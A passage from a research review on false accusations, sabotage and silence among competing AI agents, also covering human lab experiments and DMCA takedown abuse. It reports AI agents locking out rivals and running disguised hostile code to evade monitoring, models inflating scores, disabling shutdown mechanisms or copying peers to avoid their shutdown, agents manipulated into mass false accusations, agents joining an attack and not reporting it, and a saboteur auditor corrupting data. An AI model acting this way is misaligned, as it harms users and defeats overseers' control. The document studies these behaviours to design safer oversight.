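Ye and Steinhardt also suggest that a platform could consider whether the accuser and the target compete, either when it updates reputations or when it decides whether to check a report. They did not test this, but a calculation shows how it might help. Suppose half of reports against direct rivals are false, compared with a tenth of other reports, and the verifier accepts 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones. After one check, 89% of accepted reports against rivals are true, as are 99% of other accepted reports. If reports against rivals must also pass a second, independent check, the 89% rises to about 98%.

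The second check also rejects some true reports, so the platform would act on only 64% of true reports against rivals instead of 80%. The two checks must also make different mistakes. Running the same small model twice on the same accusation would add little, so the second check should use a stronger model, a person or new evidence.

The platform must also know who competes with whom. That is easy for two agents selling headphones, but *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) points out that rules can also create competition, because reviewers become competitors when review scores decide who gets access. If a marketplace admits only its 100 best agents, even a flight-booking agent gains from a headphone seller's removal. Rivals can also agree with agents in other markets to accuse each other's competitors, as they could under random pools. Ye and Steinhardt suggest occasionally requiring each agent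 to review another chosen at random, which would make this harder because the accuser could not choose its target.

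## Accusation, framing and silence in trials of AI agents

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents could get rivals removed by reporting them. In most other trials of AI agents, either the agents can vote each other out but gain nothing by removing an innocent one, or they have rivals but nobody to report them to. These trials can't show how often competitors lie, but they help distinguish false accusations caused by competition from those caused by error. Some also show agents keeping quiet about real misconduct.

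### An imaginary egg

AI Village is a public project in which AI agents from several companies work together. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and lasting memory, and they share a group chat. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a contest that twelve of them played in 2026 while building a role-playing game. Every day each agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur until the next day. A saboteur had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote out a suspect for the rest of that day.

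Technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 searched a script GPT-5 had written and claimed to find the pattern "EGG" in its white space. Every other agent went along with this, and the vote to remove GPT-5 was unanimous. GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur in the contest.

DeepSeek had no competitive motive. An innocent agent that gets another innocent agent voted out loses a colleague for the day and uses up a meeting, while any real saboteur carries on. DeepSeek isn't among the six agents that Tekofsky lists as saboteurs, who would have had a reason to blame someone else. Tekofsky reports no sign that DeepSeek concluded one thing and wrote another, so a sincere error is the most likely explanation.

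The error came from starting with a suspect and searching until something fitted. If any one way of reading an egg into an innocent script has a 1% chance of matching, an agent that tries 100 readings has a 63% chance of finding a match. A six-sided die gave each agent a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur. Even if a saboteur's script were certain to contain a match, finding one would raise the chance of guilt only from 17% to 24%. A verifier would therefore need to know how many readings an accuser had tried, but accusers usually mention only the one that worked.

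The unanimous vote added little to the evidence, because the other agents were all responding to DeepSeek's claim. In Lee and Suen's model, a second accusation carries weight because the accuser has had a separate experience of the accused, but nobody in AI Village had a separate experience of GPT-5's alleged egg. The same group also missed two real eggs. Its members had built programs that scanned new code for words related to eggs, and Claude Opus 4.6 evaded these programs by drawing an egg as a shape.

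An operator could easily mistake an apology like GPT-5's for a confession. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test of how agents respond to false blame. An agent's work is correct, but someone blames the agent for a new fault. The evidence that would clear the agent is in a system it can't reach, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. The test records whether the agent accepts the blame and whether it then damages the correct work.

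An agent that did both could make a false accusation true. For example, if agent A wrongly complains that agent B has understated how waterproof its headphones are, B might replace an accurate description with an exaggerated one and start deceiving its customers.

### Wrong votes in games with a hidden enemy

In games such as Werewolf and Among Us, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. The hostile players (werewolves or impostors) get closer to winning whenever the group expels an innocent player, so they have a competitive motive to accuse innocent players. The others (villagers or crewmates) have no reason to vote against each other, so their wrong votes are mistakes.

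In *SocialGrid* (2026), a game modelled on Among Us and played by language models, 84.3% of impostors' votes protected teammates while targeting crewmates, and no impostor voted for its partner. This shows that models can make strategic accusations when a game calls for them, but not that they would do so in a market where the rules forbid it.

The crewmates' mistakes tell an operator more. Their votes were accurate 43.1% of the time, and 62.8% of the votes relied on superficial cues such as "erratic movement". Accuracy varied with the reasoning behind the vote:

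| Crewmates' votes | Share of votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 100% | 43.1% |
| Cited concrete evidence, such as seeing a kill | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| Admitted a lack of evidence | 15.7% | 32.8% |
| Placed high trust in an impostor | 46.7% | 33.4% |

Even votes that cited concrete evidence were wrong 45% of the time. A marketplace would still make many mistakes if it trusted accusers who claimed to have seen a violation and didn't check their claims against a log.

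Other studies also found that agents often suspected innocent players. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) extracted 1,008 crewmate votes from records of Among Us games, of which 289 (29%) were against fellow crewmates. This share is only a rough guide because the wrong votes came from 80 games and the correct ones from 151. In the 100 Werewolf runs of *WOLF* (2025), suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to more than 60% as the game went on, while suspicion of villagers settled at around 45%.

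Public accusations strongly affect what models believe. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how each of 1,224 messages from Werewolf games changed the beliefs of a model on the villagers' side. They tested 40 configurations of open-weight models. Larger models were better at telling wolves from villagers based on the game's history, but accusations still influenced them strongly.

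*SocialGym* (2026) measured how calls to vote against a player affected votes in two games, Survivor and Dead Last, in which players vote each other out. When one player called for a vote against another, 65% of the other players' votes went to the named player, compared with 24% by chance. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive. After its first call against a player, the group removed that player 69% of the time. These players compete, but a call to vote someone out isn't necessarily a false accusation, because it needn't claim that the target broke a rule.

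A public accusation influences other agents, which weakens any rule that counts accusers. Suppose A accuses B, and the marketplace halts B if at least two of three other agents also accuse it. If each has a 24% chance of accusing B without hearing A, the marketplace halts B about 15% of the time. If hearing A first raises that chance to 65%, the marketplace halts B about 72% of the time on the same evidence.

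One natural deterrent in the games is retaliation. In Spyfall, the players try to identify a spy who doesn't know a secret the others share. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) describes matches in which a spy targeted innocent players, who then voted the spy out no matter how well it had answered earlier questions. An accuser faces this risk only while its target can still act.

### Agents with incompatible tasks

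Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial with a strong competitive motive but no reporting channel. Three copies of the same model each had to translate one shared program into a different programming language, so one could succeed only if the other two failed. Nobody told them about each other. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

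All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was just following its own instructions. They then began to sabotage each other by locking rivals out of the shared machine, repeatedly shutting down their programs, and running hostile code disguised as another agent's. In effect, they halted each other directly, without needing to persuade an operator.

The disguised code is the closest thing in this trial to framing a rival. In one example Anthropic published, Claude Opus 4.6 planned the disguise to get past a rival's monitoring program and did not mention getting the rival blamed. Even so, if agent A runs hostile code that appears to belong to agent B, agent C might report B in good faith, and a verifier that looked at the code would find evidence to support C's report. Signed records of who ran what would expose the disguise, as long as A couldn't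 also steal B's key.

Agents running Claude Mythos 5 ended the conflict with a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. In many of the successful episodes, agents cleaned up their hostile code, apologised in writing and asked a person to intervene.

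In some runs, agents based on the Mythos models locked out their rivals before reversing this and making peace, so a high rate of truces doesn't mean that few agents lost access. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. For an agent with customers, even a lockout that was later reversed would be a temporary false halt.

Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a contest over which version of the program performed best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and reminded itself not to appear to be "metric shopping". The other two accepted the result and abandoned their users' original instructions. A competitor could influence a halting scheme in the same way, by arguing for a standard its rivals are likely to fail instead of lying about what they did.

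Behaviour that Anthropic saw in deployment inspired this trial, but Anthropic does not describe the original case. Neither its account nor any other trial discussed here documents a deployed agent falsely reporting a rival to get it halted. This is only weak evidence that deployed agents wouldn't do so, because they have little to gain by lying to the existing hotlines.

### Spotting a liar without ignoring a lone witness

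Anthropic also tested how well models detect an unreliable source. A model acting as the listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said. The listener had no rivals and the liar followed a script, so the test measures the skill a verifier needs rather than any tendency to lie.

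As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' routing decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally performed closer to an ideal listener that stops using the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted them. This method works because three of the four scouts are honest, but an operator can't assume that most agents in a market of rivals are honest.

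In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

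In a vote on whether to halt B, an agent with evidence of B's innocence could similarly fail to speak up or to persuade the rest. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical of a single source would help them ignore liars but also make them ignore lone witnesses. It mentions that courts handle both problems by discounting testimony from people with a stake in the case while protecting a lone witness.

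### People who use agents as accusers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools such as email, chat and a memory it can edit. In two cases, a person manipulated an agent called Ash into acting against others. Ash was not competing with anyone, and the motive came entirely from the researchers.

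In the first case, a researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded it to help write a constitution for the group's chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added "holidays" with special rules, including a security test day on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash of the holiday, it sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the constitution with other agents without anyone telling it to.

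The researcher also added a list of banned members, with alleged reasons such as violence or privacy violations. When the researcher asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed members from the server, including at least one other researcher. This worked much like a halting scheme with no verifier, because Ash acted on accusations in a file without checking whether they were true or who had written them.

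The second case happened after the two weeks had ended. A researcher impersonated Ash's owner, told Ash that a named person was planning to harm the owner and others, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole mailing list, and within minutes people began asking the researcher about the message. Ash also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. The false accusation was against a person, but Ash could presumably have used the same skills to spread one about a competing agent.

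Two other agents in the study, Doug and Mira, were more careful. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to cut off the supposed impostor. But they confirmed the owner's identity by asking the account that the email had called compromised, which would have failed as a check if the accusation had been true. Each also treated the other's agreement as further support.

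Doug also gave Mira a useful warning. The same researcher had asked each of them to move a file, and Doug had refused while Mira had complied. When they compared notes, Doug pointed out that the requests followed a pattern typical of attempts to manipulate an agent, and Mira decided to stop complying. A platform that blocked all accusations between agents to prevent cases like Ash's would also block warnings like this one.

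The study shows that such manipulation is possible but wasn't designed to measure how often it succeeds. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's communication channels.

A competitor could use this kind of manipulation to hide its stake in an accusation. If the owner of A tricked the flight-booking agent E into reporting B, the marketplace would receive a report from an agent with nothing to gain. Ye and Steinhardt suggest extra checks on reports between direct rivals, but those checks wouldn't apply to E's report.

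### Agents that protect each other

Agents without a competitive motive may also be too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They asked seven leading models to evaluate another AI model or manage its files, in situations where doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the seven models to prevent the shutdown.

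All seven models sometimes protected the other model. They inflated its scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied the model to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. The protection was weaker, but still present, when the earlier collaboration had gone badly.

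*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this comparison, the evaluators protected the AI peer about as much as the employee, so loyalty to other AIs probably isn't the explanation.

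None of these evaluators stood to gain from a shutdown, so the results don't show whether a model would protect a direct competitor. The results are more worrying for schemes that rely on neutral agents, such as the random pools and random reviews described earlier. If X knows that its report will get B halted, it might overlook a real deception even though it has no stake in the headphone market. An operator could ask X only what B told its customers, without mentioning the consequences for B, but a capable model might guess them.

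### When silence is the larger problem

Agents can also stay silent about much more serious misconduct. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate during a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of the research organisation and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They used an AI classifier to search for agents that had tried or considered alerting people to what other agents were doing. It found three to six that had considered it (less than 0.5%) and none that had done it.

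An AI analysis of those few cases gave three main reasons for not reporting. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their task, some saw no easy way to reach a person but didn't look for one, and others raised their concerns with the other agents instead. The hotlines that appeared that September address the second reason, but an agent that doesn't consider reporting part of its job also needs an instruction to report.

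The agents in this incident mostly shared the goal of finding a way to cheat on their test, so none had much to gain from getting another halted. A competitor would at least have had a selfish reason to report the cheating. False reports are therefore likely to be the larger problem among rivals, while unreported misconduct is likely to be the larger problem among agents that cooperate or share a goal.

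Even when agents object, their complaints may achieve nothing. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes eleven runs in which six agents, all using the same small OpenAI model, worked together on a scientific study. In six of the runs, one agent had secret instructions to distort the results, and the others had no competitive reason to accuse it. The team always objected when it first detected a distortion. In one run, the coordinator escalated its demand for a correction six times, but the saboteur kept refusing, and the team had to submit an incomplete study.

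In another run, the agent responsible for auditing spotted an improper change to the data but dropped its objection once the saboteur had documented the change, without checking whether it was justified. When the saboteur was the auditor, it used that position to alter the other agents' code, and the final data were corrupt. These results come from one model on one task, but they suggest that a weak or dishonest verifier can fail to act on true reports as well as approve false ones.

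The importance of silence also depends on how much harm each unreported violation does. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, rivals failed to report 200 of the 500 violators and made 475 false reports. Suppose each false halt costs the innocent agent $150. If the operator halts every reported agent without checking, the false halts cost $71,250. The unreported violators then do more harm only if each causes more than about $356 of damage. If a verifier rejects nine out of ten false reports, the false halts cost about $7,100, and the threshold falls to about $36.

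A loose claim that headphones are "fine in any weather" might do less damage than that, and an operator could reasonably worry more about false reports of it. The damage from an attack on another company's servers would far exceed either figure. For such violations, an operator should accept many mistaken reports to avoid missing a true one, especially if a person can check them within minutes.

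## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists have used laboratory experiments to study what people do when they gain by misreporting someone else's work or conduct. In a laboratory, researchers know whether each report is true and can change one incentive while holding the others fixed. The false reports in these experiments do less damage than an accusation that gets a rival halted, and participants usually have only a few dollars or euros at stake.

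### Counting a rival's envelopes

For *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2007, published in a journal in 2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm had 160 students prepare letters for 30 minutes in groups of eight. Each student filled in a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside. The students then counted the envelopes in each other's boxes and rated the quality of one envelope per box on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. For a neutral count and rating, the researchers hired a US Postal Service letter carrier.

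Under the piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, multiplied by the quality rating. In the tournament, the student with the highest quality-adjusted output also won $25, and only the supervisor's assessment counted. In another version of the tournament, pay and the prize depended on the average of the assessments by the supervisor and the other seven students, so a student could win the prize by marking down a rival.

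| Pay rule | Envelopes made | Quality-adjusted, by the letter carrier | Quality-adjusted, by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| $25 prize, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| $25 prize, students' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their assessments counted towards the prize, students credited each other with 21% less than the letter carrier did. When the supervisor alone decided who won and students gained nothing by marking anyone down, their assessments were still about 8% too low, though this difference was only marginally significant. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that an emotional response to competition accounts for 47% of the undervaluation and strategy for the rest, assuming the two effects add together.

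A student who cared only about the prize would have reported that every rival had made nothing, but only 9 of about 280 counts in this version were zero. Students systematically undercounted only rivals who had made more envelopes than they had, and they typically reported a lead of four envelopes as three. They were less restrained about quality, rating a rival's envelopes about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did even when the rival had made the same number as they had. Quality is partly a matter of opinion, so a rating is harder to check than a count. A competitor with similar scruples would be more likely to exaggerate a borderline breach than to invent one.

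The prize increased output when only the supervisor judged it. When students could mark each other down, they made fewer envelopes than with no prize. Only about 60% expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with almost 90% across the whole experiment. Once Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for this expectation, the fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared. They conclude that students worked less because they expected others to cheat them. However, students stated their expectations after the work was over, and those who had done it badly may have been more inclined to expect bad reports.

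If the same thing happened in the headphone market, B's owner might spend less on improving B, because rivals have the most reason to report the leading agent.

### Reviewing a rival's pictures

In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) studied competition between people who review each other's work. Their 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition. In every round, they also scored three images by other people from 0 to 10, and the exhibitions displayed images with high scores. Each displayed image earned a fixed reward in one condition, while the creators of displayed images shared the reward in the competitive condition.

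The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an article by one of the researchers, says that some reviewers deliberately gave low scores to images competing for the same exhibition as their own. As a result, reviewers agreed with each other less. RealKM's *Brain power* (2016), a summary of the study, reports a 20% increase in the rejection rate.

Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings from people outside the experiment to check whether stricter reviewing had improved the exhibitions. Competition hadn't raised the average quality of the displayed images, because reviewers had rejected more good images along with the bad ones. A halting scheme could similarly remove more agents without improving the average conduct of those that remain.

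The reviewers didn't know who had drawn an image, but they could tell it was a competitor's because they knew which exhibition it was for. This is a problem for Dellarocas's proposal to prevent bad-mouthing by hiding traders' identities. Hiding names might stop A from singling out B, but A could still complain about every headphone seller.

*Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production* (Balietti and Riedl, 2021) used the same game to test whether larger prizes make reviewers more hostile. It analysed 171 participants in groups of nine. In one version, three exhibitions each offered two prizes of 250 tokens. In the other, the top exhibition offered one prize of 500 tokens, the middle exhibition offered two of 250, and the bottom exhibition offered four of 125. Both versions paid out up to 1,500 tokens a round.

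Balietti and Riedl called a review strategic if it gave a direct competitor less than 0.5 out of 10. Such reviews were about equally common in the two versions, but when the prizes were unequal, they were concentrated in the top exhibition. The images submitted there were no worse than the others, so lower quality does not seem to explain the pattern. Unequal prizes therefore seem to have changed where reviewers gave strategic reviews rather than how often. An operator with too few verifiers to check every report could start with those about the most profitable agents.

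### Accusing an employer to keep a job

Unlike envelope counts and picture scores, the reports in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) were accusations of wrongdoing. People could report a violation that hadn't happened, although the accuser and the accused weren't competitors. In each of 30 rounds, participants formed new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander.

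The employer could earn 50 points by breaking a fictitious law, which harmed the bystander. The employee then chose whether to report the employer to the prosecutor, who saw the report but not what the employer had done. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40. Half of the employees were less productive than the available replacement, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they made a report.

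The researchers compared four versions of the experiment. In one, whistleblowers had no protection from dismissal. In another, the employer couldn't dismiss anyone who made a report. In the third, protection applied only if the prosecutor investigated the report, and in the fourth, only if the investigation confirmed a violation. Employees said in advance what they would do if the employer broke the law and what they would do if it didn't.

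| | No protection | Automatic | If investigated | If confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported a real violation | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported a real violation | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who reported falsely | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| More productive employees who reported falsely | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
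| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

Automatic protection increased true reports, but it increased false ones much more, especially among employees who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Limiting protection to confirmed reports eliminated most false reports and left the number of true ones almost unchanged.

A halting scheme that protects accusers from retaliation could create the same temptation. If the marketplace promised not to halt any agent while its own report was under review, an agent B that expected to be halted for deceiving customers could accuse A to gain time, even if it had no interest in A's customers. Protecting only agents whose reports the verifier confirms would remove that incentive, but it would leave honest accusers exposed while they wait. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend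 their strictest rule as a policy for this reason, since courts can take years to confirm a violation. A verifier with access to complete logs might need only minutes to confirm one.

The rates of false reporting may overstate people's willingness to accuse someone falsely. The instructions avoided words such as "illegal" and described a report as asking the prosecutor to start an investigation, which an employee could do without stating anything untrue. An innocent employer paid no fine after a false report and could lose at most the chance to replace the employee.

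### Whether prosecutors trusted the reports

Prosecutors investigated 93% of reports when whistle-blowers had no protection and 65% when protection was automatic. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier version of the study, attributed this drop to false claims. By 2020 the researchers had concluded that false claims couldn't be the whole explanation. When protection required a confirmed violation, 76% of reports were true, a larger share than without protection, yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of all reports.

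The payoffs show how far prosecutors were from the best response. A prosecutor lost 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and 20 by doing nothing. If the employer was innocent, the prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating and none by doing nothing. A prosecutor who cared only about points should therefore have investigated when a report had more than a two-thirds chance of being true. By that standard, they should have investigated every report under the strictest rule and none under automatic protection. If they had given the bystander's losses the same weight as their own, the threshold would have been 40%, and they should have investigated every report in all four versions.

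Prosecutors investigated 79% of reports both when 54% were true and when 76% were, which neither standard explains. They apparently had a poor idea of how reliable the reports were. An operator that records the outcome of each check could tell its verifier what share of past reports were true.

Automatic protection didn't help to catch offenders, because prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports. With protection, 38% of violations went undetected, compared with 29% without it. Leaving aside any effect on staffing, an employer that broke the law thus made an average profit of about 13 points with automatic protection and 7 without it. Unsurprisingly, the extra reports didn't deter employers.

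### Retaliation and rewards

Mechtenberg and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which the replacement was no better than a less productive employee. Without protection, employers dismissed 77% of less productive employees who reported and 18% of those who didn't. In the original version, employers had dismissed nearly all less productive employees whether or not they reported, so reporting had almost no effect on whether they kept their jobs.

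Less productive employees reported 48% of real violations once they had a job to lose, down from 76%, and they reported innocent employers 6% of the time, down from 23%. Fear of dismissal reduced both kinds of report, but it reduced false ones more. Employees became eight times as likely to report a guilty employer as an innocent one, up from about three times. This fits Pei and Strulovici's argument that accusations become stronger evidence as they become rarer. But some of the change must have another cause, because more productive employees also reported less, and the new replacement gave them no additional reason to fear dismissal.

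Neither Carpenter and colleagues nor Mechtenberg and colleagues imposed a penalty for false reports, so their experiments can't show how large a penalty would have to be to deter them.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that rewarding people for reporting lawbreaking made them significantly more likely to do it. But Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that participants couldn't make false claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewards also attract false reports, as the economic models predict. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that rewards, fines for staying silent and simple commands all increased reporting. The effect of commands is encouraging for operators whose agents stay silent because they don't treat reporting as part of their task.

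In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier (2023) tested immunity and anonymity for employees who could report a manager for embezzlement. After the employee decided whether to report, the two played a game in which they could gain by trusting each other. The results suggest that protection could deter wrongdoing but might also harm cooperation. The same problem could arise between AI agents that have to trade with each other, but not between direct rivals that never work together.

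### Human restraints and AI agents

None of the three main experiments let a competitor invent a violation to get a rival removed. Carpenter and colleagues and Balietti and colleagues studied competitors who could only lower a rival's score, while Mechtenberg and colleagues studied false reports by people who wanted to keep a job. A prediction that combined the competitive motive in the first two experiments with the opportunity for false reports in the third would be a guess, even about people.

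Many participants chose not to lie even when lying would have earned them money. Under automatic protection, less productive employees chose not to report an innocent employer in 19% of their decisions, although a report would have secured their wage. However, the wage was only about €2.67, and they received it only if the researchers happened to pick that round as one of the three out of 30 that they paid for.

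People's willingness to harm rivals also depends on how they see the act. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) describes an experiment in which 55 students ranked rivals' work. The researchers presented it as a game because they expected many students to be truthful in anything that resembled real grading. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch found that people did less damage to their competitors when the instructions called it "sabotage". They also found more sabotage when the pay gap between the winner and the losers was larger.

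Language models can also show restraint, as the good agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations did. But a model's restraint comes from its training and instructions, and further training on bad advice can remove much of it. Restraint may also vary less among the agents in a market than among people. If 3% of people are willing to falsely report that a rival produced nothing, a market of 100 people has about three such liars. If 100 agents run on the same model with similar instructions, nearly all of them may be willing to lie, or almost none.

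Fear of retaliation may not carry over to AI agents either. Employees who lose their jobs lose income, but being halted matters to an agent only if its training or instructions make it value staying in operation. The company that owns the agent does lose money, but it can restrain the agent only if it knows what the agent is reporting. Agents may also lack the emotional response that Carpenter and colleagues think led students to mark down rivals for no gain. But language models learn from human writing and might imitate that behaviour, and experiments with people can't show which is more likely.

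## False complaints between competitors in markets

Businesses complain about their competitors to online platforms, regulators and courts, often with far more at stake than the few euros in laboratory experiments. A platform may remove the accused business within hours. Regulators and courts take months or years, and meanwhile the accused business has to pay lawyers and may have to stay out of the market. The accusers here are people and companies, but some of the rules on complaints closely resemble those an operator might write for AI agents.

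### Copyright notices against competitors

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, works much like a halting scheme. A copyright owner who finds a copy of its work online sends a takedown notice to the website or search engine. A service that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from liability for its users' infringements, and damages can reach $150,000 per work. The service loses very little by removing material that broke no rule, so it has good reason to remove material before checking the complaint.

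Most notices succeed. In an article for the American Bar Association, Google reported approving more than 97% of complaints about web search results, in under six hours on average. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the roughly 255 million addresses that copyright owners asked it to remove from Bing in the first half of 2026.

Most of those notices may well be valid, and false ones may be rejected more often. But if a verifier accepted 97% of false reports in the headphone market, agent A could expect to gain $47.50 by accusing B, after paying the $1 filing cost. The penalty for a rejected report would have to exceed about $1,580 to deter A. If the verifier accepted 10% of false reports, a penalty above about $4.40 would be enough.

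In 2006, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published an early study of nearly 900 takedown notices, most of them sent to Google. Their summary report, quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Study Chronicles DMCA Abuses*, found that 57% of the notices asking Google to remove links came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. *Robots, Pirates, and the Rise of the Automated Takedown Regime* (Carpou, 2016) cites the final article's figure of 41% for all notices to Google. The figures may differ because they cover different groups of notices.

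About 30% of the notices in the study raised an obvious legal question, such as whether copyright covered the material at all. This figure doesn't measure how many competitors lied. Even if it came from the same set of notices as the 57% that targeted competitors, the share of those 57% that were questionable could be anything from zero to just over half. Urban and Quilter did not consider targeting competitors a concern in itself. A shop is the right party to complain when a rival copies its product photographs.

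Goldman (2005), in *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter*, points out that the study's sample is weighted heavily towards Google and doesn't show how services responded to the notices. Plagiarism Today adds that the study did not separate accidental from deliberate misuse.

A decade later, for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices. Nearly every service had stories of people gaming the process, including to harass competitors. Most services removed material even when they doubted the claim, and four removed everything they received a notice about. One provider, which had a board to review borderline cases, described each refusal as "betting the company".

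Urban and colleagues also examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them about Google's web search. Nearly 30% were questionable, and in one case in 25 the targeted material didn't match the work it was said to copy. All the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated systems, some of which kept targeting websites that had already shut down. The errors are therefore better evidence of careless software than of dishonest rivals. AI agents that report each other automatically could make similar mistakes on a similar scale.

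In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the requests, and all of those were probably invalid. Without that person's requests, Urban and colleagues found that 36.8% were questionable. One prolific sender could mislead an operator just as badly if the operator judged all its accusers by the average.

Several services told Urban and colleagues that the best predictor of a poor notice was that its sender was new or infrequent, and some always had a person review notices from these senders. Ye and Steinhardt's reputation rules, RepVote and EscRepVote, instead give a new agent enough reputation to trigger a check by itself.

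### Sixty-five accounts and a T-shirt business

Google's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, used invented identities and at least 65 accounts to send fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. The men appeared to be connected with websites that sold printed T-shirts, and many of their targets were rival T-shirt shops. Google suspected that their notices against another half a million addresses were also fraudulent.

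The senders of the notices used false names, and some claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk or the Philadelphia Eagles. One who claimed to represent Musk objected to a T-shirt that read "Pharmacy Technician". Other notices came from a company called MyFrogtees LLC, but its address in New Mexico was a family home whose owner had never heard of the company.

Google's form makes senders swear, under penalty of perjury, that they own the copyright or act for the owner. It also warns that a false notice can lead to damages. Neither the oath nor the warning stopped the campaign, presumably because the senders didn't expect anyone to find them.

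In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment because the two men never appeared in court. It permanently barred them from sending false notices or creating Google accounts. According to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*, Google by then sought no money and only wanted the abuse to stop. Google's evidence was never tested at trial, and the order is hard to enforce if the men keep using false names.

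Google receives requests about more than 600 million addresses a year, so this campaign's 117,000 would have been only about 0.02% of the total even if they had all arrived in one year. A platform can therefore have a very low overall rate of fraud and still let someone badly damage a small market. An operator of AI agents would do better to track false reports separately for each market, where a sudden cluster of complaints against T-shirt sellers would stand out.

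Dishonest senders can also make true accusations. TorrentFreak's *‘Impostors’ Manipulate Google With Fake Takedown Request* describes impostors who posed as copyright owners and anti-piracy companies, apparently to push competitors down the search results. Many of the links they reported led to pirate sites, so an investigator who followed those links would have found real infringement.

Businesses can still use takedown notices to harm competitors. In July 2026, Search Engine Roundtable quoted Pedro Dias, who writes about search engines, as saying that anyone could use fake notices to take down any competitor, because Google doesn't check who sent them.

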